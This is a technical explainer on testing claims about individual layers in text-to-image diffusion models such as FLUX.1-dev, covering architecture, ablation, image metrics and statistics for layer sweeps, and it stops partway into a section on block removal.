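# How to establish what individual layers do in text-to-image diffusion models

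## How a text-to-image diffusion model is built, and in what sense it is a black box

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes it over a few dozen passes, using the prompt at every pass. The early versions of Stability AI's Stable Diffusion (1, 2 and SDXL) made the technique popular. Research on individual layers now mostly uses later models: Stable Diffusion 3.5, Black Forest Labs' FLUX and Alibaba's Qwen-Image.

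One large neural network does the denoising. It is a stack of dozens of blocks with nearly the same design, which doesn't assign a job to any of them. Training sets the weights, the billions of numbers inside the blocks, but doesn't show what each block has come to do. Knowing this would have practical uses. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *FreeFlux*, looked for the layers that depend on position so that they could add an object to a picture without changing the rest. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TexTailor*, looked for where the prompt acts, to make pictures follow it better and to save time by skipping blocks.

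### From prompt to picture

FLUX.1-dev, for example, has 12 billion weights. Black Forest Labs released it in August 2024 without a technical report, so Greenberg had to reconstruct its design from the published code (*Demystifying Flux Architecture*, 2025).

Two pretrained networks, called text encoders, first convert the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers). T5, a language model from Google, produces one vector for each token (a word or part of a word), up to a limit of 512 tokens. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match captions with images, produces a single vector for the whole prompt. Neither output changes during generation.

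The denoising network works on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, rather than on pixels. For a picture of 1024 × 1024 pixels, the latent is a grid of 128 × 128 positions with 16 numbers at each. The pipeline cuts this grid into patches of 2 × 2, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 image tokens, each representing a square of 16 × 16 pixels. The latent starts as random noise, which is determined by the seed, a number that the user can set.

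What the network learns to do with them is easiest to state from the training side. Take the latent $x_0$ of a real picture and some noise $\epsilon$, and mix them:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ is the noise level, from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 both use this straight-line recipe, which goes by the name of rectified flow. The network receives $z_t$, $t$ and the encoded prompt, and learns to predict the velocity $v = \epsilon - x_0$, the direction that leads from picture to noise. To generate, the sampler starts at $t = 1$ and walks the other way in small steps of size $\Delta$:

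$$z_{t-\Delta} = z_t - \Delta \cdot v_\theta(z_t, t, \text{prompt})$$

Each such pass is a denoising step. Some papers reverse the time scale, as in Greenberg's notation, where 0 is noise and 1 is the finished picture. The sample code on the developer's model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]*, uses 50 steps. After the last step, a decoder expands the latent into pixels. Newer systems keep the same three parts. For example, the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a frozen encoder for the prompt, a denoising transformer, and an autoencoder that converts between pixels and latents.

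Sampling steps are not spread evenly across noise levels, which matters when testing a block "early" or "late". *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Stable Diffusion 3, shifts the schedule at high resolution so that the sampler spends more steps at high noise. With the paper's shift value of 3, its formula puts the halfway step at $t = 0.75$, so disabling a block for the first half of the steps covers only the noisiest quarter of the scale.

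The update rule contains no randomness, so two runs with the same seed, prompt and settings give the same picture apart from rounding differences in the hardware. If someone changes one block in one of the runs, any larger difference between the pictures comes from that change. Nearly every experiment on layers relies on this.

### Classifier-free guidance

Left to a single pass per step, these models tend to follow the prompt rather loosely. Classifier-free guidance strengthens its influence. At each step the network runs twice, once with the prompt (giving $v_p$) and once with an empty prompt (giving $v_\varnothing$), and the sampler extrapolates from the second result through the first:

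$$\hat v = v_\varnothing + s\,(v_p - v_\varnothing)$$

At $s = 1$ this is the prediction for the prompt. Larger values of $s$ move the prediction further in the direction that the prompt adds. Guidance of this kind doubles the computation. In the settings used in *Calibri* (Tokhchukov, Mirzoeva and colleagues, 2026), 40 steps of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium take 80 passes and 50 steps of Qwen-Image take 100, while 30 steps of FLUX.1-dev take 30. FLUX.1-dev needs fewer passes because Black Forest Labs trained it by guidance distillation, in which the network learns to produce the guided result in one pass, with the guidance strength as an additional input.

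Guidance also affects how important a layer appears in an experiment. Suppose that removing a block changes the prompted prediction by $\delta_p$ and the unprompted one by $\delta_\varnothing$. The guided prediction then changes by $s\,\delta_p + (1-s)\,\delta_\varnothing$. If both changes equal $\delta$, the guided prediction also changes by $\delta$. If the experimenter removes the block in the prompted pass only, the change is $s\,\delta$, which is 7.5 times as large at a guidance scale of 7.5, the value Greenberg used for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The same block can therefore look minor or vital depending on which passes the experimenter intervenes in. FLUX.1-dev avoids this problem because it has only one pass.

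### What a block does to its input

A block receives one vector per token and returns one vector per token. In FLUX each vector has 3,072 entries, or features. The block doesn't replace its input. It computes a change and adds it:

$$x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{in}} + \text{gate} \times f(x_{\text{in}})$$

This is the residual update. The function $f$ is either an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, or a feed-forward layer, which transforms each token by itself. The gate is a vector of multipliers, one per feature, that scales the output of $f$ before it is added to the input. Tokhchukov and colleagues write a standard transformer block as two of these updates, first with attention and then with the feed-forward layer applied to the result. If the gates are zero, the input passes through unchanged.

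In FLUX, a small network inside each block computes the gates from the sum of the current noise level, the guidance strength and CLIP's summary of the prompt. So how strongly a block contributes varies with the step and the prompt.

Chain the updates together, treating each block's whole change as one term, and the output of the 57 blocks in FLUX is

$$x_{57} = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{57} g_k\, f_k(x_{k-1})$$

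where $x_0$ now stands for the tokens that enter the first block. It is tempting to read this as a list of separate contributions. It isn't one, because $f_k$ takes $x_{k-1}$ as its input, and $x_{k-1}$ already contains everything that the earlier blocks added. Take out the tenth term and all 47 later terms change too.

Attention needs a closer look, since so many claims about layers rest on it. From each token's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares every query with every key, converts the comparisons into shares that sum to one, and adds up the values in those shares:

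$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

with $d_k$ the length of a key. Where the queries, keys and values come from makes the difference between the varieties. In self-attention they all come from the image tokens, so parts of the picture exchange information with each other. In cross-attention the queries come from the image and the keys and values from the prompt. Information then flows from text to picture only, and the text vectors stay as the encoder left them.

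Joint attention puts text and image tokens into one sequence and lets every token attend to every other. For a large FLUX image, the sequence has 512 + 4,096 = 4,608 tokens. The text vectors change from block to block, as the image vectors do. By the middle of the stack, the text tokens hold a mixture of information from the prompt and from the partly denoised image, and the image tokens contain much of the prompt. Blanking the text tokens at that depth removes this mixture but leaves the prompt information that earlier blocks have already copied into the image tokens.

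### U-Net, diffusion transformer, MMDiT

Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and SDXL use a U-Net. This network shrinks the latent in stages to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again, with skip connections that carry activations (intermediate results) from the first half directly to the second. Convolutions perform much of the computation, and cross-attention brings in the prompt. This structure alone gives researchers some clues about what the layers do. A block on the coarsest grid has too little spatial resolution to represent fine texture, and the prompt enters at known places, in the same form each time.

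A diffusion transformer (DiT) lacks those clues. Every block has the same width and works on the same grid of tokens, so researchers can infer little about a block's function from its depth alone. They can, however, bypass any block without a size mismatch, because the residual connection passes vectors of the right shape to the next one.

Esser and colleagues extended the DiT into the multimodal diffusion transformer, or MMDiT. Text and image tokens have separate weights, because the two kinds of vector are quite different, but are processed together in joint attention. They compared four designs trained on the same captioned pictures. The MMDiT performed best, followed by a DiT with cross-attention, a hybrid of U-Net and transformer, and a plain DiT with text and image tokens in one sequence. This is good evidence that the MMDiT design works, but it doesn't show what any particular block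 does.

FLUX.1-dev has 19 double-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream blocks. The double-stream blocks follow the MMDiT design, with separate weights for text and image, and compute attention and feed-forward in sequence. The single-stream blocks use one set of weights for both text and image, and compute attention and feed-forward in parallel from the same input. Greenberg suggests that the single-stream blocks were an efficient way to add capacity, though the developers have never explained the choice.

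Block sizes can be calculated from the formulas in *ChunkFlow* (2026), a paper on running such models across several processors. If the feed-forward layer is four times as wide as the token vectors, a double-stream block has about 340 million weights and a single-stream block about 140 million. Nineteen double-stream and 38 single-stream blocks together have 11.8 billion weights, close to the published total. Removing a double-stream block therefore removes more than twice as many weights as removing a single-stream block. The difference is smaller if we count only the weights that act on image tokens, because these are half of a double-stream block's weights.

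Li and colleagues ran their tests on three models whose stacks compare as follows.

| Model | Blocks | Weights for text and image | Text encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 38 | separate | two CLIP models and T5 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57 | separate in the first 19, shared in the last 38 | CLIP and T5 |
| Qwen-Image | 60 | separate | Qwen2.5-VL |

Qwen-Image is the largest of them, with 20 billion weights in its denoising network according to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025). Its text encoder is a 7-billion-weight model that handles both language and images. Not all recent models have separate streams. Z-Image, which *RT-Lynx* (2026) describes alongside Qwen-Image, runs everything through a single stream with about 6 billion weights.

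The same block number can refer to different blocks. Most code counts from 0, and some papers restart the count at the first single-stream block, as *MotifFlow* (2026) does for FLUX. In a running count from 0 to 56, block 18 is the last double-stream block. If the count restarts, "block 18" can also mean a single-stream block, which is block 37 in the running count.

### Three senses of "black box"

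Anyone who accepts the licence for FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or Qwen-Image can download the weights, stop the computation at any block, and inspect or change the activations. The models are black boxes in the sense that this access doesn't explain what each block does. Greenberg's reconstruction sets out the operations inside each type of block, but a reader who understands them still doesn't know what the thirtieth block contributes to a picture of a dog. Research on layers mainly addresses this sense of "black box".

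Some developers also do not disclose their training data. Greenberg notes that Black Forest Labs has not published the dataset or training settings for FLUX.1. For its successor FLUX.2-dev, released in November 2025, the European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry records that no list of data sources could be found. Stability AI's description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, on Replicate's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* page, has one sentence on the data, which mentions synthetic data and filtered public data but names no specific source. A researcher can test what a layer does without these details, but their absence makes it harder to establish where the behaviour came from, for instance whether a layer reproduces a particular photograph because the photograph was in the training set.

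Outsiders can use some models only through an interface. FLUX.1-pro is one, and VentureBeat's *Qwen-Image is a powerful open source new AI image generator* lists GPT Image 1 and Seedream 3.0 among the closed competitors. Users can vary the prompt and any settings the company exposes, and look at the pictures, but they cannot examine or change individual layers. Results from a related open model are a weak substitute. Black Forest Labs distilled FLUX.1-dev from FLUX.1-pro, and the two share an architecture, but two networks can produce similar pictures while dividing the work among their blocks differently.

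### Why open weights are not enough

Even with full access, two features of diffusion models make the roles of blocks hard to establish. The first is that the same blocks run at every noise level. Generating an image in 50 steps with FLUX.1-dev runs each of its 57 blocks 50 times, for 2,850 block computations, and the task changes as the noise level falls. Esser and colleagues point out that at pure noise the best the network can do is aim at the average of the data, and that predictions are harder at intermediate levels. A block could plausibly help lay out the scene at high noise and sharpen edges at low noise, and removing it for the whole run would mix the two effects.

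Wei and colleagues saw something similar while adding objects to pictures. In the first few steps, attention for the new object's word was concentrated on the region where the object should go. As denoising continued, that region shrank and scattered. They were also feeding in material from the original picture, which they think suppressed the new object, so the same may not happen in the unmodified model. The observation does show that an attention map from one step can't represent the whole run. Restricting an intervention to a few steps only partly solves this problem, because a change at step 3 alters the input to every later step.

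The other feature is that a prompt has no single correct picture. Anyone can check whether a language model has named the right capital of France, but "a dog in a park" fits countless pictures, and a new seed gives a new dog. Researchers therefore have to choose a stand-in for the right answer. Wei and colleagues generated 250 pictures (50 prompts with five seeds each) and treated each one as the ground truth for later runs with the same prompt and seed. This measures how much an intervention changes the picture, even if the new picture is just as good. Tokhchukov and colleagues switched off FLUX blocks one at a time and scored the resulting pictures with ImageReward, a model of human preferences, and found that some removals even raised the score. A block that turns every terrier into an equally attractive spaniel would look important by the first measure and unimportant by the second.

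## Stating a claim about a layer and measuring its effect on images

The right measure for an experiment depends on the researcher's claim. If style means how a picture looks (watercolour, photograph, pixel art) rather than what it shows, "Layer L does style" can mean at least six things. Each meaning needs its own test, and a result that refutes one may not refute the others.

### Six kinds of claim

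| Claim | What it asserts | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | L matters to the output | Bypassing L leaves the picture practically the same |
| Necessity | The requested style fails without L | The style survives when L is bypassed |
| Sufficiency | Acting on L alone changes the style | Giving only L a prompt with another style leaves the style as it was |
| Decodability | L's activations reveal the style | On new pictures, a probe that reads L predicts the style no better than a guess made without L |
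| Specificity | Acting on L changes style more than other attributes | Objects, counts or layout change just as much |
| Mechanism | L produces the style by stated steps | A prediction that follows from those steps fails |

The claim that a layer is important is the weakest of these. Every block adds something to the tokens, so bypassing any block will probably change at least a few pixels. The claim is informative only if the researcher specifies how large a change counts as important.

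Necessity and sufficiency are easy to confuse. Suppose that two blocks can each turn a picture into a watercolour. Feeding the word "watercolour" to either one alone produces the style, so each is sufficient. But if a researcher bypasses one, the other still produces the style, so neither is necessary. The first block of the network may be necessary but not sufficient, because bypassing it could ruin the style along with everything else. That would not make it a style block. If a style survives when a block is bypassed, the model can produce it without that block, but the intact model might still rely on the block.

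Decodability is especially weak evidence in these networks because the residual connection carries information forward from block to block. If block 10 writes the style into the image tokens, a probe can read it at block 30 even if block 30 does nothing with it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about language models. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse a request, this doesn't show that the layer computes the refusal, because an earlier layer may encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on how language models explain their own decisions, summarises the distinctions as present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used.

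*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows most clearly how far these kinds of evidence can diverge. The study covers attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, in three language models. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, switching off five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to questions about adding and subtracting clock times by 1.875, which cuts the probability to about 15% of its former value. Among other types of question, the largest drop in log-probability was 0.486. A probe could read information about the task from the leading head, and restoring that head's normal activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

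Quirke tested whether the head signals which operation to perform, as these results suggest, by moving its activation from an addition question into a matching subtraction question. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 with a control activation from another subtraction question. So the activation carried general context from its prompt, not "addition" in particular. This negative result covers only the heads and tasks that Quirke tried, but it shows that a component can pass tests of necessity, specificity and decodability while the obvious explanation of its mechanism fails.

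A claim about the mechanism behind a style would also have to make a prediction that could fail. If the claim is that attention in L copies the word "watercolour" from the text tokens into the image tokens, then blocking attention from the image tokens to that word, in L only, should remove the style about as well as bypassing the whole layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sets the same standard for causal claims about features, requiring that the intervention move behaviour "through the claimed pathway".

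### Double dissociation

A layer can seem specific to style when style is just more fragile than other attributes, so that any damage to the network affects it first. Neuropsychologists faced the same problem with brain injuries and addressed it with double dissociation, in which injury to one area impairs one function and spares another, while injury to a second area does the reverse. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the classic case, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

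Here is the same design for two blocks, with invented numbers. Each cell gives the change in the share of pictures that meet the request.

| | Right style | Right number of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass block A | −30 points | −3 points |
| Bypass block B | −4 points | −25 points |

The two columns can't both depend only on the network's overall condition, as the fragility objection claims. Style falls more when A is bypassed than when B is, so the network would have to be in worse condition without A, but counting falls more when B is bypassed, so it would also have to be in worse condition without B. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves that this pattern is impossible for any two measures that rise and fall with a single underlying process. If bypassing B had instead lowered style by 12 points and counting by 1, each row would still show a larger loss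 in style, but the fragility objection would stand.

The argument compares numbers only within a column, so the two attributes don't need a common scale. A specificity claim about one layer, such as "L affects style more than layout", needs a common scale because rescaling the layout score can reverse the comparison.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the design to all 2,070 ordered pairs of 46 tasks. For each pair, it removes the 0.1% of neurons most closely tied to one task and measures the accuracy lost on the other. Removing neurons tied to a language task cut accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks from other domains by less than 0.5%.

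Blocks in image models have so far looked less specialised. Li and colleagues intervened on one block at a time and plotted the results separately for prompts about colour, shape and spatial relations. The three curves were similar. They reasonably take this as a sign that one way of strengthening the prompt will serve all three attributes. This similarity is also evidence against one block handling colour and another shape, at least if we treat each block as a single unit.

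Using double dissociation to test for separate parts can give both false positives and false negatives. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites older work in which networks with every function spread over the whole still produced double dissociations when damaged. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) found functions that could be separated, but not by removing individual units. They trained small recurrent networks on several cognitive tasks. In one type of network, removing individual units gave a score of 0.00 on their index of double dissociation. After they rotated the coordinate system so that each new axis mixed many units, removing groups of axes gave 0.37, and a looser linear transformation gave 0.47. A block could likewise keep style and content in different directions of the same 3,072 features, in which case bypassing the block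 would remove both and show no dissociation. Saha and colleagues did separate content from style in vision models, but they checked this by retrieving similar images, so it remains open whether the separation works in a model that generates images.

### Stating the scope

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the exact quantity they are estimating and the kind of intervention it refers to. For a layer in a diffusion model, that means at least the model, the denoising steps and the prompts. A usable claim might read as follows (the numbers are again invented):

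Bypassing block 30 (counting from 0) of FLUX.1-dev during the first 10 of 50 steps lowers the share of images in the requested style by at least 10 percentage points, and the share with the right number of objects by less than 3. These figures are for 1024 × 1024 images generated from 200 prompts that cover 20 named styles.

This claim is much clumsier than "block 30 does style", but it is specific enough to be proved false. It also makes it easier to tell where results disagree. If another team bypasses block 30 for the whole run and sees objects lose their structure, the two results are compatible because the interventions differ. For models with classifier-free guidance, the claim should also name the passes the researcher intervened in, because that choice alone can change the size of the effect severalfold.

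### Scores for how much the picture changed

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), LPIPS and DINOv2 similarity compare the picture from the modified run with the original from the same seed. PSNR works pixel by pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = -10\,\log_{10}(\text{mean squared difference})$$

so a typical difference of 0.1 per pixel gives 20 decibels, and higher values mean closer pictures. The weakness is that a dog moved slightly to the left is a different set of pixels. *MS-GS* (2025), a paper on 3D scene reconstruction, reports that PSNR drops steeply when one picture is offset by a few pixels, while DreamSim, a score fitted to human judgements, stays almost flat.

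LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares what an image-recognition network computes from the two pictures. At each layer $\ell$ and position $(h,w)$ it takes the difference between the normalised features $\hat\phi_\ell$, weights it by channel, and averages:

$$d(I,I') = \sum_\ell \frac{1}{H_\ell W_\ell}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert w_\ell \odot \big(\hat\phi_\ell(I)_{hw} - \hat\phi_\ell(I')_{hw}\big)\big\rVert^2$$

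The developers of LPIPS fitted the weights $w_\ell$ to human judgements of similarity. A score of zero means no difference. LPIPS is less sensitive to small shifts than older scores are, but shifts still affect it. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) measured how well scores agreed with people on whether two pictures look the same, before and after shifting one picture by two pixels. Agreement fell by 18 points for MS-SSIM, an older score that compares local structure at matching positions, and by 7 and 3 points for two versions of LPIPS.

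DINOv2 is an image encoder from Meta that learned from pictures without captions. It turns each picture into one vector, and the score for two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the pictures are identical. *DiffSim* (2024) points out that in CLIP and DINO encoders, this compression favours an object's category over fine details of its appearance. A layer that changes brushwork could therefore have a large effect on LPIPS and almost none on the DINOv2 score. A layer that moves the dog across the lawn would probably change PSNR a lot and the DINOv2 score only a little.

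None of these scores can show that a picture got worse, because swapping the original and modified pictures leaves the score unchanged. Testing whether the change differs from zero doesn't help either, since almost any intervention will produce some change. It is more useful to compare the change with the distance between images from two seeds of the same prompt, or with the change from bypassing an ordinary block.

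### Scores for whether the picture got worse

CLIP score, which many papers call CLIP-T, compares a picture with its prompt by taking the cosine between CLIP's vectors for the two. Li and colleagues instead use "CLIP Score" for a comparison between the modified and the original picture, which measures change. The score against the prompt mostly reflects whether the requested things are present. According to *WeGenBench* (2026), it stays high when a model swaps the colours of two subjects, so it would be a poor test of whether a layer attaches colours to objects. It also doesn't track quality well. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a series of five edits raised the average CLIP score slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2 on that paper's scale, while human ratings of quality fell by 44.2%.

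A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and answers in text, allows more precise questions. *TIFA* (2023) was an early version, with 25,000 ready-made questions for 4,000 prompts. Separate questions about style, colour and number are well suited to testing a specificity claim, and Li and colleagues put such questions to Qwen2.5-VL-72B. How the questions are asked makes a large difference. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), the automatic judge agreed with the majority answer of three people on 95.3% of 365 questions. On 117 questions that depend on particular evidence in the picture, agreement was only 68.4% when the judge was asked directly, without grounding its answer in that evidence.

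Errors of this size can hide a real effect. If the judge gives the wrong yes-or-no answer with probability $e$, whatever the right answer is, the measured difference between two conditions is the true difference multiplied by $1 - 2e$. At 68.4% accuracy this factor is 0.37, so a true drop of 30 points is measured as about 11.

Object counters use a detector, a network that finds and labels objects in pictures. GenEval, the best-known benchmark of this type, checks presence, number, colour and position. *DynEval* (2026) shows cases where GenEval's detector misses an object in plain view, and *Echo-4o* (2025) reports frequent errors on odd requests such as a green hotdog. *EPIC* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval had failed and judged 190 of them correct. For research on layers, such errors are worse than random noise because the intervention itself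 can cause them. An intervention that only turns photographs into loose watercolours might also make the detector miss objects, and the layer would then seem to control objects as well as style.

Preference models predict which of two pictures people would choose. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes three common ones. PickScore was trained on about 500,000 comparisons by users of a public website, ImageReward on about 137,000 rankings by expert annotators, and HPSv3 on about a million comparisons. These models come closest to measuring whether a picture is worse, but they have biases. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) finds that PickScore gives higher scores to dim lighting, muted colours and simple compositions with few details. Bypassing a block that adds detail could therefore raise such a score. The removals that raised ImageReward in the FLUX experiments of Tokhchukov and colleagues may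 be real improvements, but the score alone can't establish that. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds that preference models capture general appeal without explicitly checking whether the picture follows the prompt.

No automatic score is good enough to use alone. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings and found that the best score depended on the kind of prompt, and that CLIP was never among the top scores. *CulturalFrames* (2025) tested six scores on pictures of culturally specific subjects and found that all six correlated poorly with human ratings of image quality. A reasonable minimum for testing a claim about a layer is one score for how much the pictures change, separate questions about the attribute named in the claim and at least one other attribute, and a person looking at a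 random sample of the pictures.

### A layer sweep that rewarded copying

Li and Ye (2026), in *AttnRouter*, show why that last check matters. In May 2026 they reported a search for the layers that control image editing in Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, a 60-block model that takes a source picture and an instruction, such as to replace one object with another. The source picture and the new picture each supply 4,096 tokens to the same attention layers. In a chosen band of layers, Li and Ye blended the source's keys into the new picture's keys,

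$$K'_{\text{new}} = 0.3\,K_{\text{source}} + 0.7\,K_{\text{new}}$$

and did the same with the values. They tried this on 100 edits and scored the results in two ways: CLIP-T between the new picture and the instruction, and DINO-I, the DINOv2 similarity between the new picture and the source. Their headline number was the average of the two.

| Layers with blending | CLIP-T | DINO-I | Average | Did the model make the edit? |
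|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2193 | 0.5565 | 0.3879 | yes |
| 0–15 | 0.2231 | 0.7539 | 0.4885 | no |
| 30–45 | 0.2203 | 0.5852 | 0.4028 | yes |
| 45–60 | 0.2036 | 0.8109 | 0.5073 | no |

Layers 0–15 and 45–60 score far higher than the others on the average of DINO-I and CLIP-T. But Li and Ye looked at the pictures and found near-copies of the source that didn't follow the instruction. Near-copies can score well because DINO-I varies over a much wider range than CLIP-T and so largely determines the average. A program that returned the source picture unchanged would have a DINO-I of 1 and an average of at least 0.5 (as long as CLIP-T isn't negative), compared with 0.4127 for the best method in the paper.

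Looking at the two scores separately wouldn't have been enough either. According to the paper's text, CLIP-T is at or below the baseline in the two failed bands, but its table lists 0.2231 for layers 0–15, above the baseline of 0.2193. That band beats both the unmodified model and layers 30–45 on both scores, and only inspection revealed that it fails at the task.

Li and Ye conclude that the part of the network that matters for editing lies in layers 30–45. I think the sweep supports a somewhat narrower claim, that blending a moderate amount of source material into those layers keeps the new picture slightly closer to the source without stopping the edit. CLIP-T rose by 0.0010, and Li and Ye regard even their full method's gain of 0.0025 as within the noise. Blending in layers 0–15 or 45–60 stopped the edit, which could equally suggest that editing depends on those layers. The paper has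 no confidence intervals or human study, as it partly acknowledges.

The same experiments show why a claim should specify the denoising steps it applies to. Blending in layers 30–45 for only the first 7 of 28 steps raised the average by 0.0143, almost as much as the 0.0149 from blending in all 28. Blending only in any one of the three later 7-step windows raised it by 0.0007 or less.

### Paired comparisons and intervals

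Some prompts are harder than others and some seeds are luckier than others. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) found that the ranking of whole models by CLIP score changed with the seed even with 1,000 prompts. Experiments on layers can avoid most of this noise by running the original and the modified model on the same prompts with the same seeds, and analysing the difference for each prompt:

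$$\Delta_i = s_i^{\text{modified}} - s_i^{\text{original}}$$

If the scores with and without the intervention both have standard deviation $\sigma$, and their correlation is $\rho$, the paired differences have variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Unrelated seeds and prompts would give $2\sigma^2$, so at a correlation of 0.9 the unpaired design needs ten times as many prompts for the same precision. Pairing helps less as the intervention gets stronger, because the scores become less correlated when the images no longer resemble the originals.

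A bootstrap interval shows how precise the average difference is. The researcher draws $n$ values at random with replacement from the $n$ differences, takes their mean, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of these means. If there are several seeds per prompt, the researcher should draw whole prompts, with all their seeds, because images from the same prompt are not independent evidence. Li and colleagues, who used 633 prompts with 5 seeds each, therefore have 633 units to draw from, not 3,165.

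Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, supply an interval to work with. After they suppressed the most-attended tokens in one layer of Stable Diffusion 3, CLIP-T changed by −0.0005 on average over 553 prompts, with a 95% interval from −0.0017 to +0.0007. Half the width of the interval is 0.0012, which is about 1.96 standard errors, so

$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{0.0012}{1.96} \approx 0.00061, \qquad \text{SD per prompt} \approx 0.00061 \times \sqrt{553} \approx 0.0144$$

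The interval contains zero, but a tiny, noisy experiment would also give such an interval, so this alone is not evidence that the layer's most-attended tokens don't matter. To argue for no effect, a researcher needs to choose an equivalence margin, the largest change that would still count as negligible, preferably before the experiment. Wu and Summa use 0.002, and their whole interval lies between −0.002 and +0.002, so it supports the claim that any change in average CLIP-T is negligible by this standard.

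With 50 prompts and the same standard deviation, the result would have been quite different:

$$1.96 \times \frac{0.0144}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 0.0040$$

An interval of ±0.004 is twice as wide as the margin, so it can't fit inside it, and a study with that interval couldn't show the absence of an effect. With about 200 prompts, the interval fits only if the measured change is exactly zero. With 553 prompts and no true effect, it fits about four times in five. The standard deviation will differ for other interventions and other scores, so a researcher should estimate it in a pilot run rather than reuse 0.0144.

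The same calculation casts doubt on two statements in the paper. Wu and Summa say they had an over 99% chance of detecting a CLIP-T change of 0.001. Using the standard error implied by their interval, I get about 37%, and a 99% chance would require a change of about 0.0026. For some smaller runs with 32 prompts, they call a response flat if the intervals include zero and the average change stays below 0.002. Using fewer prompts widens the intervals and makes the first condition easier to meet, although less data should make it harder to conclude that a response is flat. One of those intervals runs from −0.0034 to +0.0025, which exceeds the 0.002 margin in both directions.

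An effect can also be detectable but negligible. When Wu and Summa suppressed the five most-attended tokens instead of one, CLIP-T rose by 0.0011, with an interval from +0.0003 to +0.0020. The interval excludes zero but reaches only to the edge of the margin. Setting a margin also doesn't help if the score misses the effect. In the editing experiment, intervening on layers 0–15 changed CLIP-T by only 0.0038, which counted as an improvement, even though the model ignored its instructions.

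### Testing 57 blocks at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive in 5% of cases where there is no effect. A researcher who tests each of FLUX's 57 blocks for an effect on, say, CLIP-T should therefore expect

$$57 \times 0.05 = 2.85$$

blocks with a "significant" effect even if none has any. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.95^{57}$, or about 95%. With three attributes there are 171 tests and between eight and nine expected false positives. Three scattered blocks with p-values just below 0.05 are what we should expect from a network with no specialised blocks at all.

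The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here a block would need a p-value below 0.05/57, or about 0.0009. This keeps the chance of any false positive in the whole sweep at or below 5%. However, the corresponding intervals are 1.7 times as wide, so keeping the original precision takes nearly three times as many prompts, about 1,600 instead of 553. A bootstrap with 1,000 resamples is also too coarse to measure p-values that small, so at least 10,000 are needed.

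The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Quirke used for some of his tests, is less strict. The researcher sorts the 57 p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the largest rank $k$ at which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{57}\times 0.05$$

and then accepts the first $k$ blocks. If the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.008, for example, it is below the threshold of 0.0088 for that rank, and at least ten blocks pass. Under fairly mild assumptions, this keeps the expected share of false positives among the accepted blocks to 5%. It suits a first search for candidates. For a claim about one particular block, Bonferroni is the safer choice.

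Neither correction accounts for choices the researcher makes during the study. *AttnRouter* plots 23 variants of its method on the same 100 edits, with only 16 or 17 edits in each category, and then picks a setting for each category. The best result from such a comparison is partly due to luck and likely overestimates the effect. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the block, the steps and the score on one set of prompts, then testing only that choice on a separate set. Because this is a single test, the ordinary 5% significance level applies.

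## Removing or rescaling a block

The most direct way to find out whether a block matters is to run the model without it. A block adds an update, $u = \text{gate} \times f(x_{\text{in}})$, to the tokens passing through it. Each kind of ablation replaces $u$ with something else.

| Variant | What replaces $u$ | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | 0 | Later blocks can work normally without the update |
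| Mean replacement | The average of $u$ over many prompts | The average says nothing about this prompt, and later blocks can work with it |
| Replacement from another run | The $u$ from a different prompt or seed | The two runs differ only in what the researcher wants to test |
| Rescaling | $s \times u$ | The effect changes smoothly with $s$ |
| Some steps only | Any of these at chosen steps, $u$ at the others | Later steps don't repair the damage |

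Bypass is popular because it needs no extra data. Tokhchukov and colleagues bypass a block by multiplying all its gates by zero. "Zeroing" often means the same thing, but it can also mean setting a block's whole output to zero. That is far more drastic because the output is a running total, so zeroing it also removes the contributions of all earlier blocks.

### Why zero isn't neutral

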